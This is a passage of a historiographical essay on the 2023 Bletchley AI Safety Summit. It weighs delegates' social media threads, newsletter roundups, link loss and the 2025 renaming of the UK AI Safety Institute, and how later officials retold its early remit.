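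There is also a gap in the accounts of the second day, since Sunak invited only a small group and neither Margetts nor Martin was there. Kak attended and published her remarks to the leaders and executives. She told them that a few companies were tightening their hold on the economy, and that she was one of "woefully few" civil society voices in the room. The UK government's notes for that day, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), cover three roundtables, all chaired by British ministers. In the one on future collaboration, the most prominent risks are disinformation and deepfakes in elections, which the notes describe as "already materialising". These present harms got more attention in that session of ministers than in most of the first day's roundtables. If the notes are right, the politicians worried more readily about their next election than about losing control of AI, but no delegate from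 that session has published an account that could confirm this.

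## Social media posts and newsletter roundups of the summit

Delegates such as Margetts and Martin published longer accounts under their own names on university websites. Other people at Bletchley wrote about the summit on X (formerly Twitter), and some of their posts are now easiest to find in copies made by others.

### A thread without its author

One of these copies is on a website that gathers recommended posts. The writer reports that "people agree way more than expected" and that ministers, heads of AI laboratories and safety researchers all supported protecting infrastructure, testing models continuously and coordinating globally. The site prints this opening twice and shows no author, date or replies.

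A post quoted without its author, date or replies fails most of the tests that historians apply to a participant's account. Readers cannot tell whether the writer was in the room or had something to promote, and a word like "expected" means little if they don't know who expected it. The post might have been written the same evening or from memory a year later. If another delegate contradicted it, readers won't see the objection. A historian might also count the same person's views twice without realizing it.

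The thread's wording makes it possible to identify the author. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, copied the same thread into *On the UK Summit*, his post about the event, and gave the author's name as Kanjun. The campaign group Connected by Data sent out a digest of the summit that November, which links to a thread by "Kanjun Qiu of Imbue AI". Hogarth, the chair of the taskforce, shared the thread and praised Qiu's "nuanced and thoughtful contributions" at the summit. He had a reason to promote a favourable account, but no reason to name someone who hadn't attended.

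Neither compiler gives a date, but Qiu must have written the thread within three weeks of the summit's opening. Qiu mentions the announcement of further summits in South Korea and France, so the thread cannot predate the summit. The digest links to the thread and lists a Commons debate on 20 November as still to come, so Qiu posted it before then. The number in the address of a post on X encodes the time of posting, so the digest's link could date the thread exactly even if the thread disappeared.

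Mowshowitz's copy of Qiu's thread runs to more than twenty paragraphs, and the later ones change the meaning of the first. Qiu lists four things delegates disagreed on: when a model becomes too dangerous to release openly, when to restrict the training of larger models, what tests should come before release, and how much responsibility for misinformation falls on developers rather than social media companies. A law on frontier AI would have to settle most of these. The full thread describes agreement on general aims and disagreement on rules, but the anonymous copy includes only the part about agreement.

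Qiu also gives details that other records can confirm. One demonstration showed a language model inventing users for a fake university and writing code to create a thousand profiles that mixed misinformation into everyday posts. Qiu cites a study in which models giving career advice suggested "diplomat" to affluent users 90 per cent of the time and "historian" to poor ones 75 per cent of the time. This is probably what Clifford meant when he told MPs on 8 November that a model had given less ambitious advice to people who seemed working class. Hogarth wrote that his team showed its work on societal harms in a separate session, so Qiu may have spent the first round at Schaake's roundtable. If so, the claim about how much people agreed is based partly on one table of about 35 people.

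Knowing that Qiu wrote the thread also helps in judging its complaints. Qiu thought the summit had almost ignored agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, and Imbue was building them. Qiu also mentions that the company had used AI to analyse public comments for the US Department of Commerce. Both remarks could be true even though they suit Imbue, but a reader of the anonymous copy could not have taken the company's interest into account. The thread is still one of the fullest accounts of the summit by anyone from an AI company.

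### Two compilers and their selections

Mowshowitz and Connected by Data both preserved a record of the summit without setting out to. Mowshowitz pasted in the text of posts and commented on them from a distance, which makes Qiu's words easier to find. Connected by Data, which had helped to organise some of the events it listed, mostly supplied names, titles and links. Its list makes Qiu's surname and employer easier to find.

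The compilers chose very different things to keep:

| Item | *On the UK Summit* | Connected by Data |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' letter to Sunak | One sentence, about Marcus signing it | Near the top of the summit coverage |
| Harris's embassy speech | Not mentioned | Linked, with a note that it echoed civil society's concerns |
| Statement by civil society delegates | Not mentioned | Linked |
| AI Fringe | Not mentioned | Sessions listed for each day |
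| Statement by Chinese and Western scientists that AI may pose an existential risk | Printed in full | One link |

Mowshowitz quotes posts by nine people. Three spoke for the government (Sunak, Hogarth and Clifford), four worked for AI companies (Qiu, Hassabis, Yann LeCun of Meta and Karim Beguir of InstaDeep), and two, Lennart Heim and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researched AI governance and risk. None came from a union or a group campaigning on present harms from AI. He also reprints statements welcoming the AI Safety Institute that Clifford had collected, seven of them from technology executives and one from the American commerce secretary.

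Mowshowitz complains that the official summary of the summit covered "not the risks that count", by which he means extinction. He reads the Bletchley Declaration with the same priority, calling its paragraph on bias, privacy and fairness unobjectionable and then asking, "Any actual content?" Connected by Data describes the same document as beginning with the existing uses and harms of AI "before focusing on the frontier". Both descriptions are accurate, but the campaigners led with a part that Mowshowitz treated as a formality.

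The roundups also include different critics. Mowshowitz records that the campaign group Control AI objected that the Declaration did not mention extinction, and that PauseAI wanted regulation to begin before training. The digest includes a staff member of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, who wrote that nobody had ever held a summit for racist algorithms. A historian who had only one of these roundups would misjudge what the summit's critics mainly wanted.

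The digest covers more of the dispute. It includes talks by the Existential Risk Observatory and a poll from the AI Safety Communications Centre, although its compilers had campaigned for the other side. But it preserves very little of what anyone wrote. If a link to a thread fails, the reader has only the digest's brief description, such as "who was excluded" for a thread by Jeni Tennison, a member of Connected by Data's own staff.

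Both compilers may have chosen Qiu's thread only because they followed Hogarth, who had many readers interested in the summit and good reason to share a delegate's praise. Its appearance in both roundups may therefore not be independent evidence that it mattered. An angry thread by an equally observant delegate might have reached neither. Later readers would then find the favourable thread in several places and could mistake the number of copies for the number of people who agreed with it.

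Mowshowitz misspells Hogarth's name once and shortens the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to "Long Resilience". These slips are in words he typed himself, and the posts he pasted are probably more reliable. He also interrupts Qiu's thread with his own remarks. After the figures on career advice, he asks whether this is bias at all, since rich people really do have advantages in becoming diplomats. A hurried reader could easily attribute that remark to Qiu in a copy that loses the page's formatting.

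### How much has disappeared

The best figures on how many posts disappear come from the Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 3,000 public tweets every half hour from 8 March to 27 April 2023, 4.8 million in all, and checked every day until 15 June whether each was still visible.

By the end of the study, 18 per cent of the tweets had disappeared. For 11 per cent of all tweets, the account had been made private, suspended or deleted. For the other 7 per cent, only the tweet was gone. Three per cent of tweets vanished within a day, 10 per cent within a week and 15 per cent within a month. Half of those that vanished did so within six days, so a historian who began saving posts a week after an event would already have missed many. About 6 per cent of the tweets disappeared and later came back, so a missing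 post has not always been deleted.

Verified accounts lost 9 per cent of their tweets and unverified ones 21 per cent, and the missing tweets tended to come from newer accounts with few followers. Posts by ministers and company heads have therefore probably survived better than those of a warehouse worker who posted about an algorithm that week. But Chapekis and colleagues studied ordinary tweets from a few months earlier and followed them for about three months at most, so their figures do not measure what share of the posts about Bletchley survives three years later.

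Chapekis and colleagues took a random sample of nearly a million web addresses that Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, had recorded between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023 a quarter no longer worked, including 38 per cent of those from 2013 and 27 per cent of those from 2020. If the pages in a digest from November 2023 disappeared at the same rate as those from 2020, more than a quarter would be gone by now. The real loss is probably smaller, since many of the digest's links lead to newspapers and government departments, and the study found that only 5 per cent of the outside links on news sites were dead. The study did not count pages whose text had changed while the address still worked. For a historian these can be worse than missing pages, because the reader has no sign that anything has changed.

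### Searching X and the archives

Historians could judge a compiler's selection better if they could compare it with everything people posted that week. X made this much harder in 2023 by withdrawing the free interface academics had used to collect posts in bulk, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026). Anyone with an account can still search by hand, but that is a poor way to find out what was typical.

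The European Union has tried to restore researchers' access to X's data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it had stopped researchers from accessing its data independently and made applying for access difficult (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan in which X promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop prohibiting them from scraping it (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X had six months to carry out the plan, which the EU's advisory board on the law had judged insufficient in June. Musk is trying to overturn the fine with the American government's support (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). The law's access rules are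 meant for research into risks to European society, and a history of a British summit might not qualify.

Web archives fill some of the gaps. The UK Government Web Archive keeps the social media accounts of government bodies, but it may not include the threads that Hogarth and Clifford posted under their own names. Common Crawl takes periodic snapshots of part of the web. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of pages, including pages that visitors submit, so it may hold a particular post only because someone saved it at the time.

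Newsletters tend to last better than social media posts because people copy them whole. A private website holds a copy of *AI #27*, an earlier issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter. In it, with the summit a few months away, he advised readers hoping to influence events to get ready, which is useful evidence of whom he was writing for. Subscribers who keep their email also have a version that the author cannot revise, which is useful for checking the online text.

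### Writing for followers

After the summit Hogarth wrote that his team had started with four safety goals and now had "4 wins": a global consensus on risk, government testing of models, partners for that testing, and further summits. Mowshowitz's roundup also includes the five objectives that the government published in September, and government testing of companies' models was not among them. The taskforce had wanted access to models since June, so Hogarth may have been describing a real private aim, but a reader of his post would think the summit had done exactly what its organisers had announced.

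He also wrote that, before the summit, "only AI companies could test for safety". But the Alignment Research Center, his taskforce's partner, had already tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had allowed those tests, so he may have meant that outsiders could not require them. The post was too short to explain that distinction, and leaving it out makes the summit look more important.

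Clifford's account of the summit varied with his audience. On X he wrote that there was "a lot more agreement between key people" than Twitter arguments suggested. A week later, when MPs asked him what had been hardest to agree on, he named three subjects, including bias. The two statements can both be true, but nobody on X had made him answer the MPs' question. Like Qiu, he was also comparing the summit with arguments on X, which is a low standard for agreement.

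LeCun and Hogarth agreed in public, though they were speaking to different followers. LeCun welcomed the new institute because it might bring hard data to a field "rife with wild speculations". Hogarth replied that they agreed on many things, including the need to study risks more rigorously, and did not respond to the insult. The exchange is some evidence of reconciliation, but also of LeCun's continuing contempt for the people who had helped to put AI safety on the agenda.

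Mowshowitz quotes only a handful of the people who were at the summit, and those who did not post are missing altogether. Civil servants rarely comment publicly on negotiations, and China blocks X, so Chinese delegates had little reason to use it. People with an institute to launch or a company to promote had much more reason to post. The posts are therefore good evidence of what the people posting wanted known that week, but poor evidence of the general mood at Bletchley.

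### Quoting private individuals

Historians can reasonably name and quote ministers, officials, company heads and campaign spokespeople when they post about their public work. Qiu, who attended a government summit for a company and wrote about it publicly, belongs in the same group. For anyone else, a historian should paraphrase the post, leave out the name and ask permission before quoting. Removing the name alone does not protect the writer, because a search for the exact words can identify them, as it did here. A historian should not republish a private person's deleted post from an archive without their consent.

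## The renaming of the AI Safety Institute and the retelling of 2023

The AI Safety Institute was at most a few days old when delegates posted about Bletchley in November 2023, and they did not know what it would become. On 14 February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, and some of the people responsible for it began to describe its early work in terms that suited the new name. Readers can compare these later descriptions with the many details the institute had already published about itself.

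### What ministers announced

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the institute would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on criminal misuse of AI. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

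The mention of free speech is odd, because none of the institute's main public texts had described a role for it in that area. The closest its plans came was testing whether models could help run disinformation campaigns. Officials may have been thinking of Washington, where Trump had just returned to office.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, still the chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security". Ten days later, in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told MPs that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

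Others thought the institute was giving up part of its work. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. In Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) contrasted Hogarth's statement with the social harms that Sunak had asked the institute to examine.

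### Testing "from the start"

Hogarth had led the institute and the taskforce before it, so few people knew its work better, but he also had to reassure staff, AI companies and new ministers that the institute would carry on. Readers can check what he said against four texts from before the renaming. The UK government issued a launch press release on 2 November 2023, and ministers presented a fuller plan to Parliament in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Hogarth reported on progress just before the Seoul summit in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). In November 2024, Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, looked back on its work in *Our First Year*.

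| Date | Text | Security risks | Bias and other effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Launch press release | Loss of control | "social harms like bias and misinformation" |
| November 2023 | Launch document | Help for malicious users, weak safeguards, loss of control | One of four priorities for testing |
| May 2024 | Progress report | Test results on cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomy | No test results; a new programme on society's resilience |
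| November 2024 | First-year post | Tests on the same four subjects | "impacts on society", the last of five subjects for testing |
| 14 February 2025 | Renaming press release | Weapons, cyber attacks, crime | No focus on bias |
| 24 February 2025 | Kyle's statement | The same, and loss of control | Left to other parts of his department |

Hogarth's claim holds best for the tests the institute published. The results of May 2024 covered four subjects, all about dangerous abilities or the safeguards against them. Ilott and Leung explained that the institute could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. Tests on weapons are more likely to be sensitive than tests on bias, so the public record probably understates the security work. The launch document also gives a reason for specialising, which is that only governments can test for some national security risks,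 because the tests require secret knowledge.

The claim is wrong about what the founders set out to do. In the launch document, officials planned to test models for "biased outputs and reasoning", privacy harms, psychological effects and "systemic discrimination". They expected to build on the work of the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose staff later complained about the renaming. The team acted on the plan to test for bias at once and, according to Clifford, showed delegates at Bletchley evidence of class bias in a model's career advice.

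The institute's grants suggest the same, though the evidence about them is weaker. Meyer reported that it had invited applications for research on how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce social biases when transport or emergency services used it. Ilott and Leung confirm only that the institute was funding research into "systemic risks". In his progress report, Hogarth had justified the programme on resilience by arguing that many risks would come from "the deployment of the model in a given context". Campaigners against AI's present harms had made much the same argument for years.

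The meaning of "security" had also changed. In the 2023 launch document, officials defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks, which would cover only part of one of the four priorities. In 2025 ministers used "security" for threats to the nation and for crime. A reader might therefore wrongly take the launch document's sentence "Both AI safety and security are in scope" as confirming Hogarth's statement.

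The statement would be fairer if it said that the institute had concentrated on security in practice, though its written remit was broader. Figures for staff and spending on each subject in 2024 would show how far the institute's work differed from the plan, and could be requested under freedom of information law.

Kyle's claim that the work would not change is weaker, since the criminal misuse team was new. He also described the renaming differently to Parliament and to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, on the same day. He told Parliament about priorities the team had always had. In a letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that "this change" brought the institute into line with public expectations, and that he had instructed it to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from.

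### Paris and the later summits

Sunak had told the Bletchley delegates that their summit was the first of "a series of international safety summits", with South Korea and France as the next hosts. The Seoul summit followed that plan in May 2024. According to Ilott and Leung, 28 international partners agreed there that frontier models should not have certain abilities without suitable safeguards, and 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models.

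France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit. Meyer reported that the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the audience he had not come "to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity". Vance recalled AI safety as the title of a conference a couple of years earlier. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, as did Britain, which had started the series. The British government cited concerns about global governance and national security, and renamed the AI Safety Institute within days.

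Meyer read the renaming as part of a British strategy of aligning with Trump. The timing and the line about free speech both fit that reading. But the same press release announced a new name, a joint team with the Home Office and an agreement with Anthropic, all of which must have taken weeks to prepare. Vance's speech can hardly have caused them, though Trump's election the previous November might have. Kyle's own explanation was that Britain could not gain from AI without managing its risks. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists".

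Meyer also suggested that the institute was no longer concerned with AI escaping human control. The press release of 14 February does not mention that danger, but Kyle's statement of 24 February does, citing a scientific report led by Bengio which warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". An account based only on the press release would be wrong, whether Kyle was answering critics or had intended this all along.

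India held the next summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit, the second title in a row without the word "safety".

### How a known outcome changes the story

People who know how something ended find it hard to remember how uncertain it once looked, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Before Richard Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher odds than they had to the outcomes that occurred. They had no reputation to protect, so people defending a policy would probably misremember at least as much.

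Ilott and Leung's post simplifies the sequence of events. They begin with world leaders at Bletchley concluding that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and write that the government "responded by launching the world's first AI Safety Institute". But Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October, before the summit opened. It grew out of a taskforce that ministers had created in April mainly to spread the use of AI, and which later changed direction. Ilott and Leung quote only the Bletchley Declaration's sentence on catastrophe and leave out its paragraph on bias and fairness in daily life.

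Founders also tend to emphasise the parts of a plan that survived. The same post includes the government's plan to put the institute on a "statutory footing", which would have given it a basis in law. Neither the press release of February 2025 nor Kyle's statement mentions this plan, so a historian who began with those later texts might not learn that the government had once promised a law. In late 2026 the institute still had no legal power to demand access to models.

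Names can mislead in a similar way. Ilott and Leung called the Paris meeting the "Third AI Action Summit", although neither of the first two had that name. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave Sunak credit for "establishing the AI Security Institute", according to the transcript published by an MP who questioned him (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), but Sunak established it as the AI Safety Institute. Nobody was trying to deceive, but a reader who knew only the later name might think Sunak had founded a security agency.

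The institute left the old wording of the progress report and the first-year post on its website and added a dated note about the new name. The 2024 report gives the institute's X account as @AISafetyInst, but the website now links to @AISecurityInst. If the institute renamed the old account, its posts from 2024 now appear under a name it adopted later.

Later events also affect how people judge the original decision. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote that the institute's creation looked like "a more shrewd bet with each passing day", citing AI agents that had hacked governments. That may be a sound judgement of the institute's value, but it is not evidence that ministers foresaw such attacks in 2023. They also described a British industry that had emerged around the institute and the Bletchley summit and that included GovAI and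 Faculty. Both organisations were already operating before the summit, though it may have helped them.

### Sunak's later views

In November 2025 Sunak told the columnist Parmy Olson that, on AI, "the right thing to do here is not to regulate". He justified this by saying that companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the researchers in London who tested their models. In *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, Olson (2025) judged that his view had "softened considerably" since he organised the summit.

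Sunak had changed his mind less than this suggests, because he had opposed early regulation in 2023 too. In a speech on 26 October that year, he asked how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand", as quoted in ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses*. Asked about regulation the same morning, he said that encouraging innovation had historically served Britain well, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. A week later, in his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said that only the companies had tested new models until then and "that must change". His remedy was an agreement with the companies rather than a law.

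Sunak's reason for not regulating changed. In 2023 he argued that the government did not yet understand the technology well enough, which implied that laws might be sensible once it did. The Institute for Government (2023) took him to be describing the position "for now". By 2025 the institute had spent two years studying the models, which somewhat weakened that argument, and he argued instead that voluntary testing worked. His position had moved from "not to rush to regulate" to "not to regulate". He had also set up the arrangement he was praising, which gave him a reason to think well of it.

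In September 2026, the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote, citing Politico. Access returned only after 17 days. The interruption is a good argument against making testing depend on the companies' goodwill. It would be unfair to use it as evidence that Sunak ignored an obvious danger in November 2025, because that would repeat the mistake of judging an earlier decision by what happened later.

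By the time he spoke to Olson, Sunak had paid posts as an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. For the Anthropic post, he had to describe his record to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted former ministers' jobs, and its *Advice Letter* (2025) summarises what he wrote. He said he would give his fees to a charity that he and his wife had founded. He could not lobby or contact the British government on Anthropic's behalf for two years after leaving office, until July 2026. The committee also published its advice on the Microsoft post in October 2025. Fortune (2026) lists the bank Goldman Sachs as a third company he advises.

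Sunak told the committee that the landscape had clearly changed since his time in office, and gave the renaming of the institute as one example. Kyle and Hogarth had presented the renaming as continuity. The committee had to decide whether what Sunak knew from government was out of date, so it suited him to stress how much had changed. Ministers wanted the companies and the institute's partners to think that little had changed. Neither account is false, but a historian who had only one would misjudge how much changed.

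He opposed regulation before he took the new posts, so they do not explain that view, but they may have influenced what he remembers. In March 2026 he told a Goldman Sachs conference in Birmingham that his work with the two technology companies had left him "even more convinced" of how quickly AI would change things. Two months later, he recalled that the company heads at the Downing Street meeting of May 2023 had stressed speed. They may well have done so, but he had also said that his recent work strengthened his own views on that point.

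### The institute in late 2026

In July 2026, Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and divided the rest of the technology department among other ministries. Months later, the footer of the institute's web pages still listed it as part of the technology department.

On 29 November the institute's directors sent Burnham a letter, and the institute published it the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. In a passage that Burnham read to MPs, they wrote that they believed, but were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much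 more capable systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser, brought company executives' warnings into Downing Street in 2023, according to Dunn's informants. Burnham told MPs that his own statement came from talking to the institute and the companies, so he was relying on much the same channels as Sunak. The two prime ministers, from rival parties, reached similar conclusions, but their agreement carries less weight because their sources overlapped.

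In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham set out four aims for an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should be a force for good and kept from "bad actors". The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. In the Chatham House article *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that any such guardrails will need support from the United States and China.

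The institute now focuses more on frontier risk than it did at its launch, and loss of control, which the renaming press release left out, has become the government's leading concern. Someone writing in 2027 could claim that the institute had focused on loss of control "from the start" and cite the four priorities of 2023, which included it. The launch document was broad enough to support several different accounts of the institute's history.

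In 2025 ministers kept fraud and child abuse imagery in the institute's remit, and both are present harms, so they were not simply separating future dangers from present ones. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, observed in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* that the new focus covered harms with "a clear perpetrator". This explains most of what ministers kept, but not loss of control, where the danger would come from the AI system itself. Bias usually has no perpetrator in this sense, since an employer's software can reject the wrong people without anyone intending it.

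Some research on AI's effects on society did continue. In late 2026 the AI Security Institute's home page still featured a large study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people. The 2023 plan had listed persuasion as a tool for malicious users and as an effect on society, so the topic fitted both the old remit and the new one.

In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle left bias to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of correcting it, and to his department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that systems are safe and reliable. Neither is a standing body with its own researchers and early access to models. When ministers broke up that department, they moved online safety and disinformation to the culture ministry, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, which does not list a new home for work on AI bias. *UK wants to lead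 the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was still struggling to agree which risks new rules should cover. There is also no institute for dismissal by algorithm or predictive policing, which the unions and campaigners had raised with Sunak in 2023.
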